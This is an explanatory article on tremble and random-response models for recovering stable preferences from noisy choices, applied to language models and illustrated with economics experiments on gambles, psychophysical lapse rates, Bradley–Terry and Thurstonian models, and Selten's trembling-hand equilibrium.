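# Recovering stable preferences from language models' noisy choices: tremble and random-response models

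## What does it mean for a language model to have a preference if its answers vary?

Tremble and random-response models are statistical models of choice. They assume that a chooser gives some answers at random, regardless of the options, and bases the rest on an underlying preference, which researchers try to estimate from all the answers. Economists and psychologists built such models to describe people. Researchers now also fit them to large language models, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

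Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would rather receive a pet parrot or a kayak, and tells it to name exactly one of the two. A question of this kind is a forced choice. The researcher puts the same words to the model 100 times, always in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The model names the parrot 60 times and the kayak 40 times. Quite different states of affairs would produce that count:

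- The model has a weak preference for the parrot. Each answer is close to a toss-up, with a slight tilt.
- The model has a strong preference for the parrot, and random answers hide most of it. If 80 of the answers were coin flips and the other 20 all named the parrot, the expected count would again be 60.
- The parrot gained from its place in the question. A model that names whatever comes first 60% of the time gives this count if the parrot always comes first, and the reverse count if the kayak does.
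- Several preferences take turns. One of them favours the parrot and governs about 60 of the conversations, while another favours the kayak and governs the rest.

The 100 answers cannot show which of these is true, and more than one may be. To tell them apart, the researcher has to vary the question, add other options, and state a specific assumption about how the model chooses.

### How a forced choice produces an answer

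A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, study choices that take a single token. In their illustration, the model must reply with only "A" or "B" to choose between two investment portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5%, compared with 12% for Option B, and a standard deviation of 10%, compared with 20% for Option B.

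Before replying, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Among replies that name one of the two labels, the chance of an A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_B)/\tau}}$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the logits of the two labels and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before sampling. At a temperature of 1, a logit gap of about 0.41 gives a 60 to 40 split. Nothing inside the model has to change between one query and the next for its answers to differ.

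Buchanan and Foster prove that this procedure is equivalent to a standard model in economics, the random utility model. In that model, each option has a fixed score plus an independent random shock, and the option with the highest total wins. If the shocks follow the skewed Gumbel distribution, the winning probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Buchanan and Foster therefore interpret the difference between two logits as a difference in utility. This interpretation assumes that logits rise linearly with utility, at the same rate in every question, which the equivalence does not prove. The logit for "A" could also be high because the model tends to answer "A" whatever the option, so their estimates include a constant for the first position.

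A researcher can get the logit gap from a single pass of an open-weight model, without the 100 queries, because anyone can inspect the model's internal numbers. Companies usually hide the logits of their commercial models, so Buchanan and Foster ask these models the same question repeatedly and count the answers, as they would with a person.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the randomness enters earlier, during the reasoning. By the time the model reaches its answer, it may put nearly all the probability on one letter, yet its answers may still split 60 to 40 over many conversations because the reasoning differed in each. The logits at the end of one chain of reasoning describe only that chain, but counting final answers over many conversations still gives an estimate of the overall split. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict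 language model preferences*, let such models finish reasoning, take only the final choice as data, and discard any output that names neither option.

### What the forced format hides

A forced choice doesn't let a model answer that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and added two possible answers, "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, these two made up 48% to 100% of the answers. A 60 to 40 split in a forced choice may therefore come from a model that would have declined to rank the options if the question had allowed it.

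Forced answers of this kind also obscure comparisons that do carry information. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values from its abstract answers and checked the ranking against the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and then discarded them. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. Too few decisive choices remained to rank the values, so the drop is weak evidence that the models' values and choices conflict.

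Position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears, is easiest to see when the options are close in value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" regardless of which option was labeled A. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They interpret "always A" as a learned way of expressing indifference, and support this by showing that their fitted utilities predict unseen choices much better after they average over the two orders.

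That interpretation goes a little further than the evidence. A habit of favouring "A" that had nothing to do with indifference would also decide close choices and be outweighed by strong preferences, and averaging would help there too. On either account, the remedy is counterbalancing, or showing each pair equally often in both orders, so that a model that always answers "A" comes out at 50–50. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested. They randomised the order and also estimated the bias as a separate term, so that it would not count towards any option's score.

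### Direction, strength and ordering

The choice probability, $p$, is the chance that the language model picks a given option when asked the same question again. The 60 parrots in 100 answers give an estimate of 0.6. The statistical models assume that each option has a latent score, its utility, and that these utilities underlie the choice probability. The difference between two options' utilities is the utility gap, $\Delta$. Its sign shows which option the language model prefers (the preference direction), and its size shows how strongly (the preference strength).

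An ordering extends direction from one pair to a whole set of options by ranking them all, with ties allowed. The preferences must be complete, meaning that every pair has a winner or a tie, and transitive, meaning that if the parrot beats the kayak and the kayak beats an umbrella, the parrot beats the umbrella. If preferences over a finite set meet both conditions, one can always assign the options numbers that reproduce the ranking.

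Those numbers don't measure the strength of a preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, any rescaling that keeps their order represents the same preferences, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 100, 2 and 1. Measuring how much more an agent likes one thing than another requires a cardinal scale, on which the differences between numbers are meaningful. The traditional way to construct one is to have the agent choose between lotteries. Models of noisy choice use frequencies instead, so an option chosen over its alternative 95 times in 100 gets a larger utility gap than one chosen 60 times in 100.

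This shortcut depends on having the right account of the noise. The gap is small if the 40 kayak answers reflect a near tie, but it could be very large if they are half of 80 coin flips. The direction of the preference is safer to infer, since fair coin flips favour neither side and the parrot is ahead on average in both cases.

There is some evidence that in language models, too, the strength of a preference is less stable than its direction. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment choices and found that their rankings were almost always consistent. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third asset that was worse than both others in every respect, could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. These changes rarely altered which asset the model preferred unless it was close to indifferent. If a 60 to 40 split reflects the strength of the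 model's preference, the model is close to indifferent, so the direction of that preference is among the less secure.

### Two formulas for a noisy choice

To turn utility gaps into choice probabilities, researchers mostly use one of two models. Both give the core choice probability, $F$: the probability of choosing an option when no random response occurs. (Tremble models add the coin flips on top.)

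In the Bradley–Terry model, $F$ is the logistic function of the utility gap:

$$F(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = u_A - u_B$$

This is the softmax formula again, with utilities in place of logits and a temperature of 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

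In the Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, an option has no single fixed utility. Each time the question comes up, chance draws a utility for each option from that option's own normal distribution, and the larger draw wins. If the means are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and the standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, then

$$F(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

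where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Here the utility gap is the difference between the means.

Suppose the parrot beats the kayak 60 to 40 and the kayak beats the umbrella 75 to 25, with no random responses and no position bias. Under Bradley–Terry, the utility gaps add up, so the odds multiply, as Hamilton and colleagues show. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the parrot should beat the umbrella at 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% of the time. The Thurstonian model with equal standard deviations predicts 82.3%. A researcher would need many thousands of answers to notice the difference, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Researchers often choose between them for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives easier computation as one reason for preferring Bradley–Terry.

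The standard deviations matter more when they are free to vary, as in the version that Mazeika and colleagues fit. If two options' mean utilities differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the option with the higher mean 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it picks that option only 59% of the time, which is close to the parrot's result.

The third pair also tests whether Bradley–Terry scores fit the model's choices. If the model chose the umbrella over the parrot in most conversations, no three scores could match all three results. The researcher would then need another explanation, such as the mixture of several orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose.

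### Preference as a pattern in choices

In these choice models, attributing a preference to a language model means saying that its choices follow a pattern *as if* they came from a utility for each option plus some noise. The language model need not want what it chooses. Chawla and colleagues say explicitly that they mean only this and imply nothing about the mechanism. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure.

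Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern counts as a preference, though the statistics are the same whichever view is right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, behaviourists identify preferences with patterns of choice. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, and that a machine without such states can at most behave in a way that an observer can interpret as choosing. Functionalists ask what role the supposed preference plays, and on one version of their view, preferences are real to the extent that the best theories of the behaviour need them.

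The as-if reading can still be tested. Utilities fitted to the model's choices on some pairs should predict its choices on pairs left out of the fitting. If the model answered entirely at random, these predictions would be no better than chance.

Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that language models represent utilities internally. They trained simple linear readouts on the models' internal activations and found that, in larger models, these predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the language model uses it when choosing. Researchers can use a random-response model to recover a preference without knowing whether it does.

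The kind of preference measured also depends on what the model is choosing between. The parrot question elicits a stated preference, because no one gets a parrot as a result of the answer. Wang and colleagues tried to measure revealed preferences by making each model carry out the task it had picked, such as sorting a short list or a long one.

### Where the interpretation makes a difference

Studies of AI systems' values depend on these models more than their headlines suggest. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this exchange rate from utilities fitted to a large number of forced choices. The rate depends on the strength of the preferences as well as their direction, so it also depends on the fitted model's assumptions about noise.

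Social scientists have begun to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and they might interpret a 60 to 40 split in a model's answers as a sign of divided public opinion. That interpretation has some basis if the model's answers reflect several coherent preferences, with different ones active on different occasions, though the proportions need not match those of any real population. But if the split comes mainly from random answers, researchers can't use it to learn how opinion divides.

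People also delegate decisions to language models. Buchanan and Foster mention negotiation, lending and advice on household saving, where instructions never cover every case and the model's defaults decide the rest. If the model's preferences are cyclic, others can exploit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps, she has paid thirty cents and holds the stamp she started with.

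Even when the model's preferences aren't circular, a person who delegates a choice to it sees only one of the 100 answers. If the model only weakly prefers the parrot, the 40% chance of getting a kayak matters little by the model's own scores, because the two options score nearly the same. If the preference is strong but random answers obscure it, each kayak is a mistake by those scores, and the person would do better to ask several times and take the majority answer.

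## Where do tremble models come from, and what other accounts of error are there?

People, too, change their answers when an experimenter repeats a question. Since the 1950s, researchers have asked people to choose between two gambles and then offered them the same pair again a little later. In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (2010), Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues list seven such experiments and report that it is not unusual for people to switch on 15% to 30% of repeated choices. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published one of the seven in 1998. Its 92 participants chose twice from each of 40 pairs of gambles and switched in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4%.

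Economists' theories of choice did not allow for inconsistent answers. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability, adds the results, and takes the gamble with the higher total. Someone who did this exactly would give the same answer every time, unless the two totals were equal. Rival theories had the same problem. Hey (1999), in *Comparing Theories*, points out that a strict reader would have to reject all of them, because none fits every answer in any sizeable set of data. To compare the theories, economists had to explain how a person whose preferences fit a theory might still give answers that contradict it.

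### Three explanations of one 80 to 20 split

Loomes and colleagues used a pair of gambles in which one offers an 80% chance of €22 and the other a 55% chance of €36. Both otherwise pay nothing. Suppose that a person who faces this pair many times picks the €22 gamble 80% of the time.

The simplest explanation is a constant error. The person prefers the €22 gamble, but on any question whatsoever has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ of naming the wrong option:

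$$P(\text{preferred option}) = 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 whether the person likes the €22 gamble a little more or a lot more. Camerer and Harless (1994) relied on this assumption in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*. Under it, the answers carry no information about preference strength. Hey shows that any two sets of utilities that imply the same list of correct answers fit the data equally well.

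A tremble model with a certain core choice gives the same probabilities. With a tremble rate of $\alpha$, the person flips a coin on a share $\alpha$ of the questions and otherwise always picks the preferred option ($F = 1$). Half of the coin flips land on the preferred option anyway, so

$$P(\text{preferred option}) = (1-\alpha)\cdot 1 + \alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The two formulas agree when $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$, so an error rate of 20% corresponds to a tremble rate of 40%. Published error rates and tremble rates therefore need converting before they are compared. If the core choice is also noisy, it causes some of the errors, and doubling the error rate overstates the tremble rate.

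Someone who errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$ each time gives two different answers to a repeated question with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. If constant error were the only cause of switching, and everyone erred at the same rate, switching rates of 15% to 30% would mean error rates of about 8% to 18%, or tremble rates of about 16% to 37%.

The second explanation takes its name from Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of perception in the 19th century. John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) applied it to gambles. In their version, the person tries to work out which gamble is worth more but measures the difference with some error. If the error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

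$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose the person's utility for a prize is its square root. The €22 gamble is worth $0.8\sqrt{22} \approx 3.75$ and the €36 gamble $0.55\sqrt{36} = 3.30$, a utility gap of 0.45. With $\sigma = 0.54$, the person picks the €22 gamble 80% of the time. If the experimenter raised the €22 prize to €30, the gap would grow to 1.08 and the person would pick that gamble about 98% of the time, whereas a constant error rate would leave the figure at 80%. Apart from notation, this is the Thurstonian model with the same standard deviation for every pair. If the error follows a logistic distribution instead, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

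In the third explanation, random preferences, the person makes no mistakes. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1963 that people's tastes shift from moment to moment, as when someone feels bolder on one occasion and more cautious on the next. Each choice follows exactly from whichever utility function is active at the time. Suppose the utility of a prize $x$ is $x^r$, where a lower $r$ means more caution, and the person draws a new $r$ for every choice. The €22 gamble wins whenever

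$$0.8\cdot 22^{r} > 0.55\cdot 36^{r}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r < \frac{\ln(0.8/0.55)}{\ln(36/22)} \approx 0.76$$

If every value of $r$ between 0.2 and 0.9 is equally likely, that happens 80% of the time. Both answers are sincere. Similarly, a language model might alternate between several preferences, an idea that Chawla and colleagues develop as a mixture of orderings.

Random preference models are easy to confuse with the Thurstonian model because utilities are random in both. The Thurstonian model draws a utility separately for each option, whereas a random preference model draws a whole utility function, which the person uses to judge both gambles.

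### Choices with an obviously better option

The numbers above were chosen so that all three explanations fit the 80 to 20 split. Their predictions differ for an easier question, which Loomes and colleagues use to separate Fechner error from random preferences. One gamble offers a 50–50 chance of €20 or nothing, and the other a 50–50 chance of €20 or 5 cents. The second gamble dominates the first, meaning it's never worse and sometimes slightly better.

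| Explanation | Chooses the €22 gamble over the €36 gamble | Chooses the dominated gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 80% | 20% |
| Fechner error, $\sigma = 0.54$ | 80% | 42% |
| Random preferences, $r$ from 0.2 to 0.9 | 80% | 0% |

Fechner error predicts poorly here because an even chance of 5 cents adds only 0.11 to the gamble's expected utility. This is much less than the typical error, so the model predicts that the person will often pick the dominated gamble. With random preferences, the person never picks it, because every utility function that increases with money gives the other gamble a higher expected utility.

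Loomes and Sugden's 92 participants also faced five pairs in which one gamble dominated the other, twice each. They chose the dominated gamble in 13 of 920 cases, or 1.4%. The switching rate on the other pairs implies a constant error of about 10%, which would have produced around 94 such choices. Random preferences come much closer, but they can't account for the 13 dominated choices. If those all came from trembles, in which a participant picks either gamble with equal probability, about 13 other trembles should have landed on the better gamble, for a tremble rate of nearly 3%.

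One defence of the Fechner account is that people may notice and discard dominated options before they start evaluating, as prospect theory assumes. (Prospect theory is a rival to expected utility in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort probabilities.) Some of Hey's own evidence supports this. When 125 people at an economics congress in Tokyo ranked eleven gambles all at once, they violated dominance surprisingly often. Hey concludes that people avoid dominated gambles when the dominance is obvious but not necessarily otherwise. A random-preference model alone would rule out violations in both settings, so its success with the simple pairs may be partly due to how easy those pairs were.

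To avoid the problem, Loomes and colleagues designed a test without dominance. They asked people what sure sum was as good as a given gamble, and what probability of winning €120 was as good. Each person answered both questions six times for each of six gambles. If noise affects how a person values each gamble, as in a Fechner model, gambles with more variable cash values should also have more variable probability values. If instead a person's preferences vary randomly, but only in their attitude to risk, a riskier gamble with a higher expected value should have more variable cash values but less variable probability values than a safer gamble.

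Loomes and colleagues concluded that their data are strong evidence against the usual Fechner assumptions. They also found that people's underlying preferences systematically violated transitivity, which no account of error could explain.

### Which explanation fits the data best?

Camerer and Harless used constant error to compare theories of preference, which were their main interest. Earlier tests usually counted the answers that agreed with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Once a researcher assumes an error rate, every pattern of answers has a probability. Hey gives the example of ten questions on which expected utility theory allows only "all left" or "all right". If the true pattern is "all right" and the error rate is 10%, the chance of one left followed by nine rights is about 3.9%. The chance of strictly alternating answers, which take five errors, is about 0.0006%.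 Both patterns contradict the theory, but the alternating one is far stronger evidence against it.

Camerer and Harless applied the method to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. They ended up with a menu of four theories that gave the best fit for their complexity:

- mixed fanning, in which aversion to risk first rises and then falls as the gambles on offer improve
- prospect theory
- expected utility
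- expected value, in which people simply maximise their average winnings

Expected utility did well when both gambles in a pair could pay the same prizes and poorly otherwise, but these results don't test the assumption of constant error.

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, did test it. They needed many answers from each person, so they used Hey and Orme's data, in which 80 people answered 100 questions on two occasions several days apart. For every person, they combined each of nine theories of preference with constant error and then with Fechner error.

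Which kind of error fitted better depended on the person and the theory. With expected utility theory, Fechner error fitted better for 46 of the 80 people when both sessions were combined. With one version of rank-dependent theory, in which people distort probabilities according to how the prizes rank, constant error fitted better for 48. Carbone and Hey also tested whether one kind of error tended to fit each person better across all nine theories. The tendency was statistically significant for 53 people, with Fechner error fitting better for 32 and constant error for 21. The software could not guarantee finding the best fit with constant error, so these numbers may slightly understate how well constant error fitted.

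Carbone and Hey infer that how people err is related to how they choose. A researcher who assumes the wrong theory of preference may therefore pick the wrong account of error, and vice versa.

In *Comparing Theories*, Hey had 222 people choose between 15 pairs of gambles and fitted several combinations of assumptions to their choices. The original Camerer–Harless approach, with one error rate for everybody, fitted worst. The Hey–Orme approach, with Fechner error and separate parameters for each person, fitted best. On average, the probability of a person's actual answer was 0.74 under the first approach and 0.83 under the second, after a penalty for extra parameters. Because the approaches differ both in their error model and in whether parameters vary between people, this gap alone doesn't show that Fechner error fits better.

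But those two approaches differ in more than the kind of error. Hey suspects that the main fault of the Camerer–Harless approach was treating people as identical, and his figures support this. Keeping the constant error but giving each person their own error rate closed about four-fifths of the gap in fit, and about seven-tenths in the Tokyo ranking experiment.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared all three accounts, alone and in combination, using two samples of 46 people who each faced 90 choices. Random preferences with a tremble, combined with rank-dependent theory, fitted best. Random preferences need the tremble because without it the model assigns zero probability to choosing a dominated gamble. A single such choice would then rule out the model, however well it predicted everything else.

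They also found that as people gained experience, they trembled less often and their choices moved closer to expected utility theory. A person's tremble rate can therefore change during an experiment, and an early estimate may be too high for later choices. The sample sizes match those of Loomes and Sugden's 1998 experiment, which had 92 people and 45 pairs shown twice. The two studies probably share their data, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence for random preferences.

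Economists now mostly treat the tremble as an addition to one of the other accounts. Peter Moffatt and a colleague published a statistical test for its presence in 2001. Conte, Hey and Moffatt (2009), in *Mixture models of choice under risk*, added it to Fechner error:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = (1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

They fitted this to the answers of 53 students, who each went through 100 problems on five different days, and estimated a tremble rate of just over 1%. This is far below the 16% to 37% needed for trembles alone to explain all the switching. The model's Fechner error already accounted for mistakes in close choices, which left little for the tremble to explain.

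### Lapses and guesses in psychophysics

Psychologists who study perception arrived at almost the same formula. In a typical experiment, a person sees two lights and says which is brighter. If the researcher plots the share of "right-hand light" answers against the difference in brightness, the points usually form an S-shaped curve. Even when the difference is unmistakable, people occasionally blink or press the wrong button, so the curve can level off before it reaches 0% or 100%. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, gives the usual equation:

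$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\kappa)\,F$$

Here $F$ is a normal or logistic curve. The lapse rates are $\gamma$, the height of the floor, and $\kappa$, the distance from the ceiling to 100%. When the task is to detect a stimulus, researchers often call $\gamma$ the guess rate, because it is then the chance of answering "yes" when no stimulus is present.

If $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are equal, this is a tremble model with a fair coin, and each is half the tremble rate. If they differ, the coin is biased. For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.06 and $\kappa$ is 0.02, the person answers without regard to the lights 8% of the time, and chooses the right-hand light in three-quarters of those answers.

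Zhang shows that lapse rates could reflect a sensible choice to save effort, as well as carelessness. In his model, a person decides how finely to distinguish between similar stimuli. Telling them apart takes effort, and the effort is greatest when the answers have to change sharply from one stimulus to the next. A larger reward for correct answers makes more effort worthwhile.

Zhang worked out the best response for such a person at four levels of reward, simulated 100 answers at each of 19 stimulus levels, and fitted the usual curve to the results. As the reward rose eightfold, each of the two fitted lapse rates fell from about 0.21 to 0.009. If lapses are treated as coin flips, the tremble rate fell from about 42% to about 2%. The fitted curve also became more than three times as steep in the middle.

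No human took part, so this is only a prediction about people, but it does expose a weakness in how researchers interpret tremble rates. Zhang's simulated person always takes the stimulus into account. The best response stops short of complete certainty, and the fitted equation counts that shortfall as lapses. A high estimated tremble rate therefore does not prove that a person or model was answering at random.

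### Luck in games and hierarchies

Contests between players can be treated like choices between options, with a win in place of a preference and skill in place of utility. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, add a coin flip to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

They call $\alpha$ the luck parameter. One can imagine the players deciding a share $\alpha$ of their games by coin toss and the rest by skill. Roulette has an $\alpha$ of 1. A game like chess, which has no element of chance, could have an $\alpha$ of 0, and poker and backgammon would fall in between.

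The luck parameter covers only wins that would still happen if the opponent were infinitely good, which have probability $\alpha/2$. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of luck, which includes a slightly weaker chess player beating a slightly stronger one. Such wins happen often, and the Bradley–Terry part of the model already accounts for them.

Jerdee and Newman also multiply the skill gap by a second parameter, the depth of competition. This is the number of skill levels between a typical pair of competitors, where someone one level higher wins 73% of the time. They fitted both parameters to 15 sets of results. In the sports and games, from Scrabble to tennis, typical opponents were less than two levels apart, and most of these data sets showed little sign of luck in the narrow sense. Social hierarchies among humans and animals were deeper, from about 3.5 levels for friendship nominations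 in high schools to about 100 for captive hyenas, and often showed some luck.

So underdogs win at sports mainly because they are nearly as good as their opponents, while in a steep hierarchy even a very low-ranking animal sometimes wins a confrontation. Some of the data sets are sparse, and the exact figures for those depend on Jerdee and Newman's prior assumptions about depth.

### Selten's trembling hand

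"Tremble" has a different use in game theory. Reinhard Selten introduced trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in 1975 to deal with games that have too many Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but some implausible outcomes meet this condition.

Suppose two people each write "yes" or "no" in secret, and each wins €10 if both write "yes" and nothing otherwise. Both writing "no" is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone, even though both would do better if they both wrote "yes". Selten rules out this equilibrium by supposing that each player might write the wrong word by accident. If there is any chance that the other person will write "yes" by accident, writing "yes" is the better choice, so only the equilibrium in which both write "yes" remains.

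Selten's slips are hypothetical. The theorist shrinks their probability toward zero and keeps an equilibrium if it is the limit of sensible play along the way. Nobody observes the slips or estimates how often they occur, and both players' preferences are known from the start. In a tremble model of choice, the researcher has to estimate both the preferences and the tremble rate from the answers.

An experiment could still use both ideas. Camerer and Harless suggest that their method might help compare refinements of Nash equilibrium, including Selten's. The error rate would then measure how often real players depart from the equilibrium that each refinement predicts.

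## What does a random-response term do to choice probabilities?

Whatever curve describes the core choice, a tremble model has the same form. The chooser can arrive at option A by a coin flip, with probability $\alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$, or by comparing the options, with probability $(1-\alpha)F$. Adding the two gives

$$p = \alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,F$$

Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a choice unaffected by anything that normally explains choices. Under this definition, $\alpha$ can't depend on the utility gap. Chawla and colleagues added a random-response term to their model because language models often refuse to choose, especially in difficult ethical dilemmas, and may state that they are picking at random. If such refusals are more common in hard comparisons, a single $\alpha$ for all pairs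 is only an approximation.

The same formula also describes errors in recording answers. Suppose the chooser never trembles, but someone writes down the opposite answer in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Then

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon(1-F) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)F$$

which is the tremble formula with $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies this problem in the data that developers use to train language models, where each label records which of two answers is better. In one set of its simulations, up to 40% of the labels are reversed at random, which is equivalent to a tremble rate of 80%. The choices alone can't show whether a chooser flipped coins or a clerk flipped labels.

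With $K$ options, a random response lands on each with probability $1/K$, so

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha}{K} + (1-\alpha)\,F_k$$

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) uses this version for a chooser who always picks the best option when not trembling. *Detecting an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2020) uses it for a chooser whose intended choices are also random. With four options and a tremble rate of 0.2, an option the chooser never intends to pick is still chosen 5% of the time, and one it always intends to pick is chosen 85% of the time.

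### What survives the coin flips

Subtracting one half from both sides of the two-option formula gives

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-\alpha)\left(F - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, the factor $1-\alpha$ is positive, so $p$ is above one half exactly when $F$ is. In the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models, $F$ is above one half exactly when the utility gap is positive. Coin flips therefore never change the preference direction, however many there are. If $F$ favours the parrot over the kayak and the kayak over the umbrella, so does $p$, and the ordering survives too. The proof for $K$ options is just as short, because the $\alpha/K$ terms cancel:

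$$p_j - p_k = (1-\alpha)(F_j - F_k)$$

The coin flips shrink every lead by the same factor. Since $F$ lies between 0 and 1, $p$ lies between $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a child whose attention lapses on 5% of trials and who therefore gets at most 97.5% right, however easy the task.

If the tremble rate is the same for every pair, it also preserves the order of the leads. Bradley–Terry choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They do so because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and is therefore at least as large as either. A uniform tremble preserves this property because it applies the same increasing formula to all three probabilities.

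A tremble rate that varies between pairs can change which pair looks closest. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, with no trembles in either pair. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. If the chooser flips a coin on 80% of the questions about A and C, the observed rate is only 59%. The most lopsided pair now looks like the closest, although weak stochastic transitivity still holds because it only requires A to beat C at least half the time.

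The result about direction holds without the logistic curve or coin flips. *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice* (Komarova, 2026) considers a chooser whose momentary utilities include symmetric random noise and who doesn't always pick the option with the higher utility at that moment. The majority choice still shows the direction if the chooser picks that option more than half the time, and equally reliably whether it is A or B. The tremble rate can differ from question to question.

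With three or more options, recovering the ranking requires errors to be more evenly spread. In one of Komarova's examples, a chooser sometimes misses the best option and then picks among the others with equal probability. The ranking can still be recovered as long as the best option is chosen more often than each of the others. But suppose the chooser sometimes overlooks B and compares only A with C. A can then be chosen without being compared with B, and how often that happens depends on how good C is. Komarova shows that when such oversights are unbalanced, opposite rankings can produce the same choice probabilities, so the researcher can't tell them apart without knowing the exact distribution of the noise.

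### Recovering the core choice probability

Solving the two-option formula for $F$ removes the coin flips from an observed choice probability:

$$F = \frac{p-\alpha/2}{1-\alpha}$$

If a model picks the parrot 66% of the time and its tremble rate is 0.2, then its probability of picking the parrot when it doesn't tremble is $F = (0.66-0.10)/0.80 = 0.70$. Correcting for the tremble raises the estimated Bradley–Terry utility gap from 0.66 to 0.85.

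The correction is much larger near the ceiling. With the same tremble rate, an observed 89% becomes 98.75%, and the gap rises from 2.1 to 4.4. At 90%, the formula gives a core choice probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite gap. An observed 95% would give 1.06, which is impossible for a probability. In that case, either the model picked the favourite unusually often by chance, or the assumed tremble rate is too high.

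The formula also multiplies any error in $p$ by $1/(1-\alpha)$. With 60 parrots in 100 answers, the standard error of $p$ is about 5 percentage points. At a tremble rate of 0.8, the corrected estimate is 100%, but its standard error is about 25 points.

All of this requires a value for $\alpha$, which the researcher usually has to estimate from the same answers. A wrong value distorts the estimated strength of a preference much more than its direction. For example, an observed 66% for the parrot corresponds to a core choice probability of 77% if $\alpha$ is 0.4 and 90% if it's 0.6, but the parrot is ahead at every permissible value.

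### Trembling and caring less

A chooser can also become less consistent because its preferences weaken, as when every utility gap is multiplied by the same factor below 1. Raising the temperature does this when the choice is a single token. The table compares halving every gap with a tremble rate of 0.39, chosen so that both give the same choice probabilities at an original gap of 2.

| Utility gap $\Delta$ | Original choice probability | Every gap halved | Tremble rate of 0.39 |
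|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99% | 80% |

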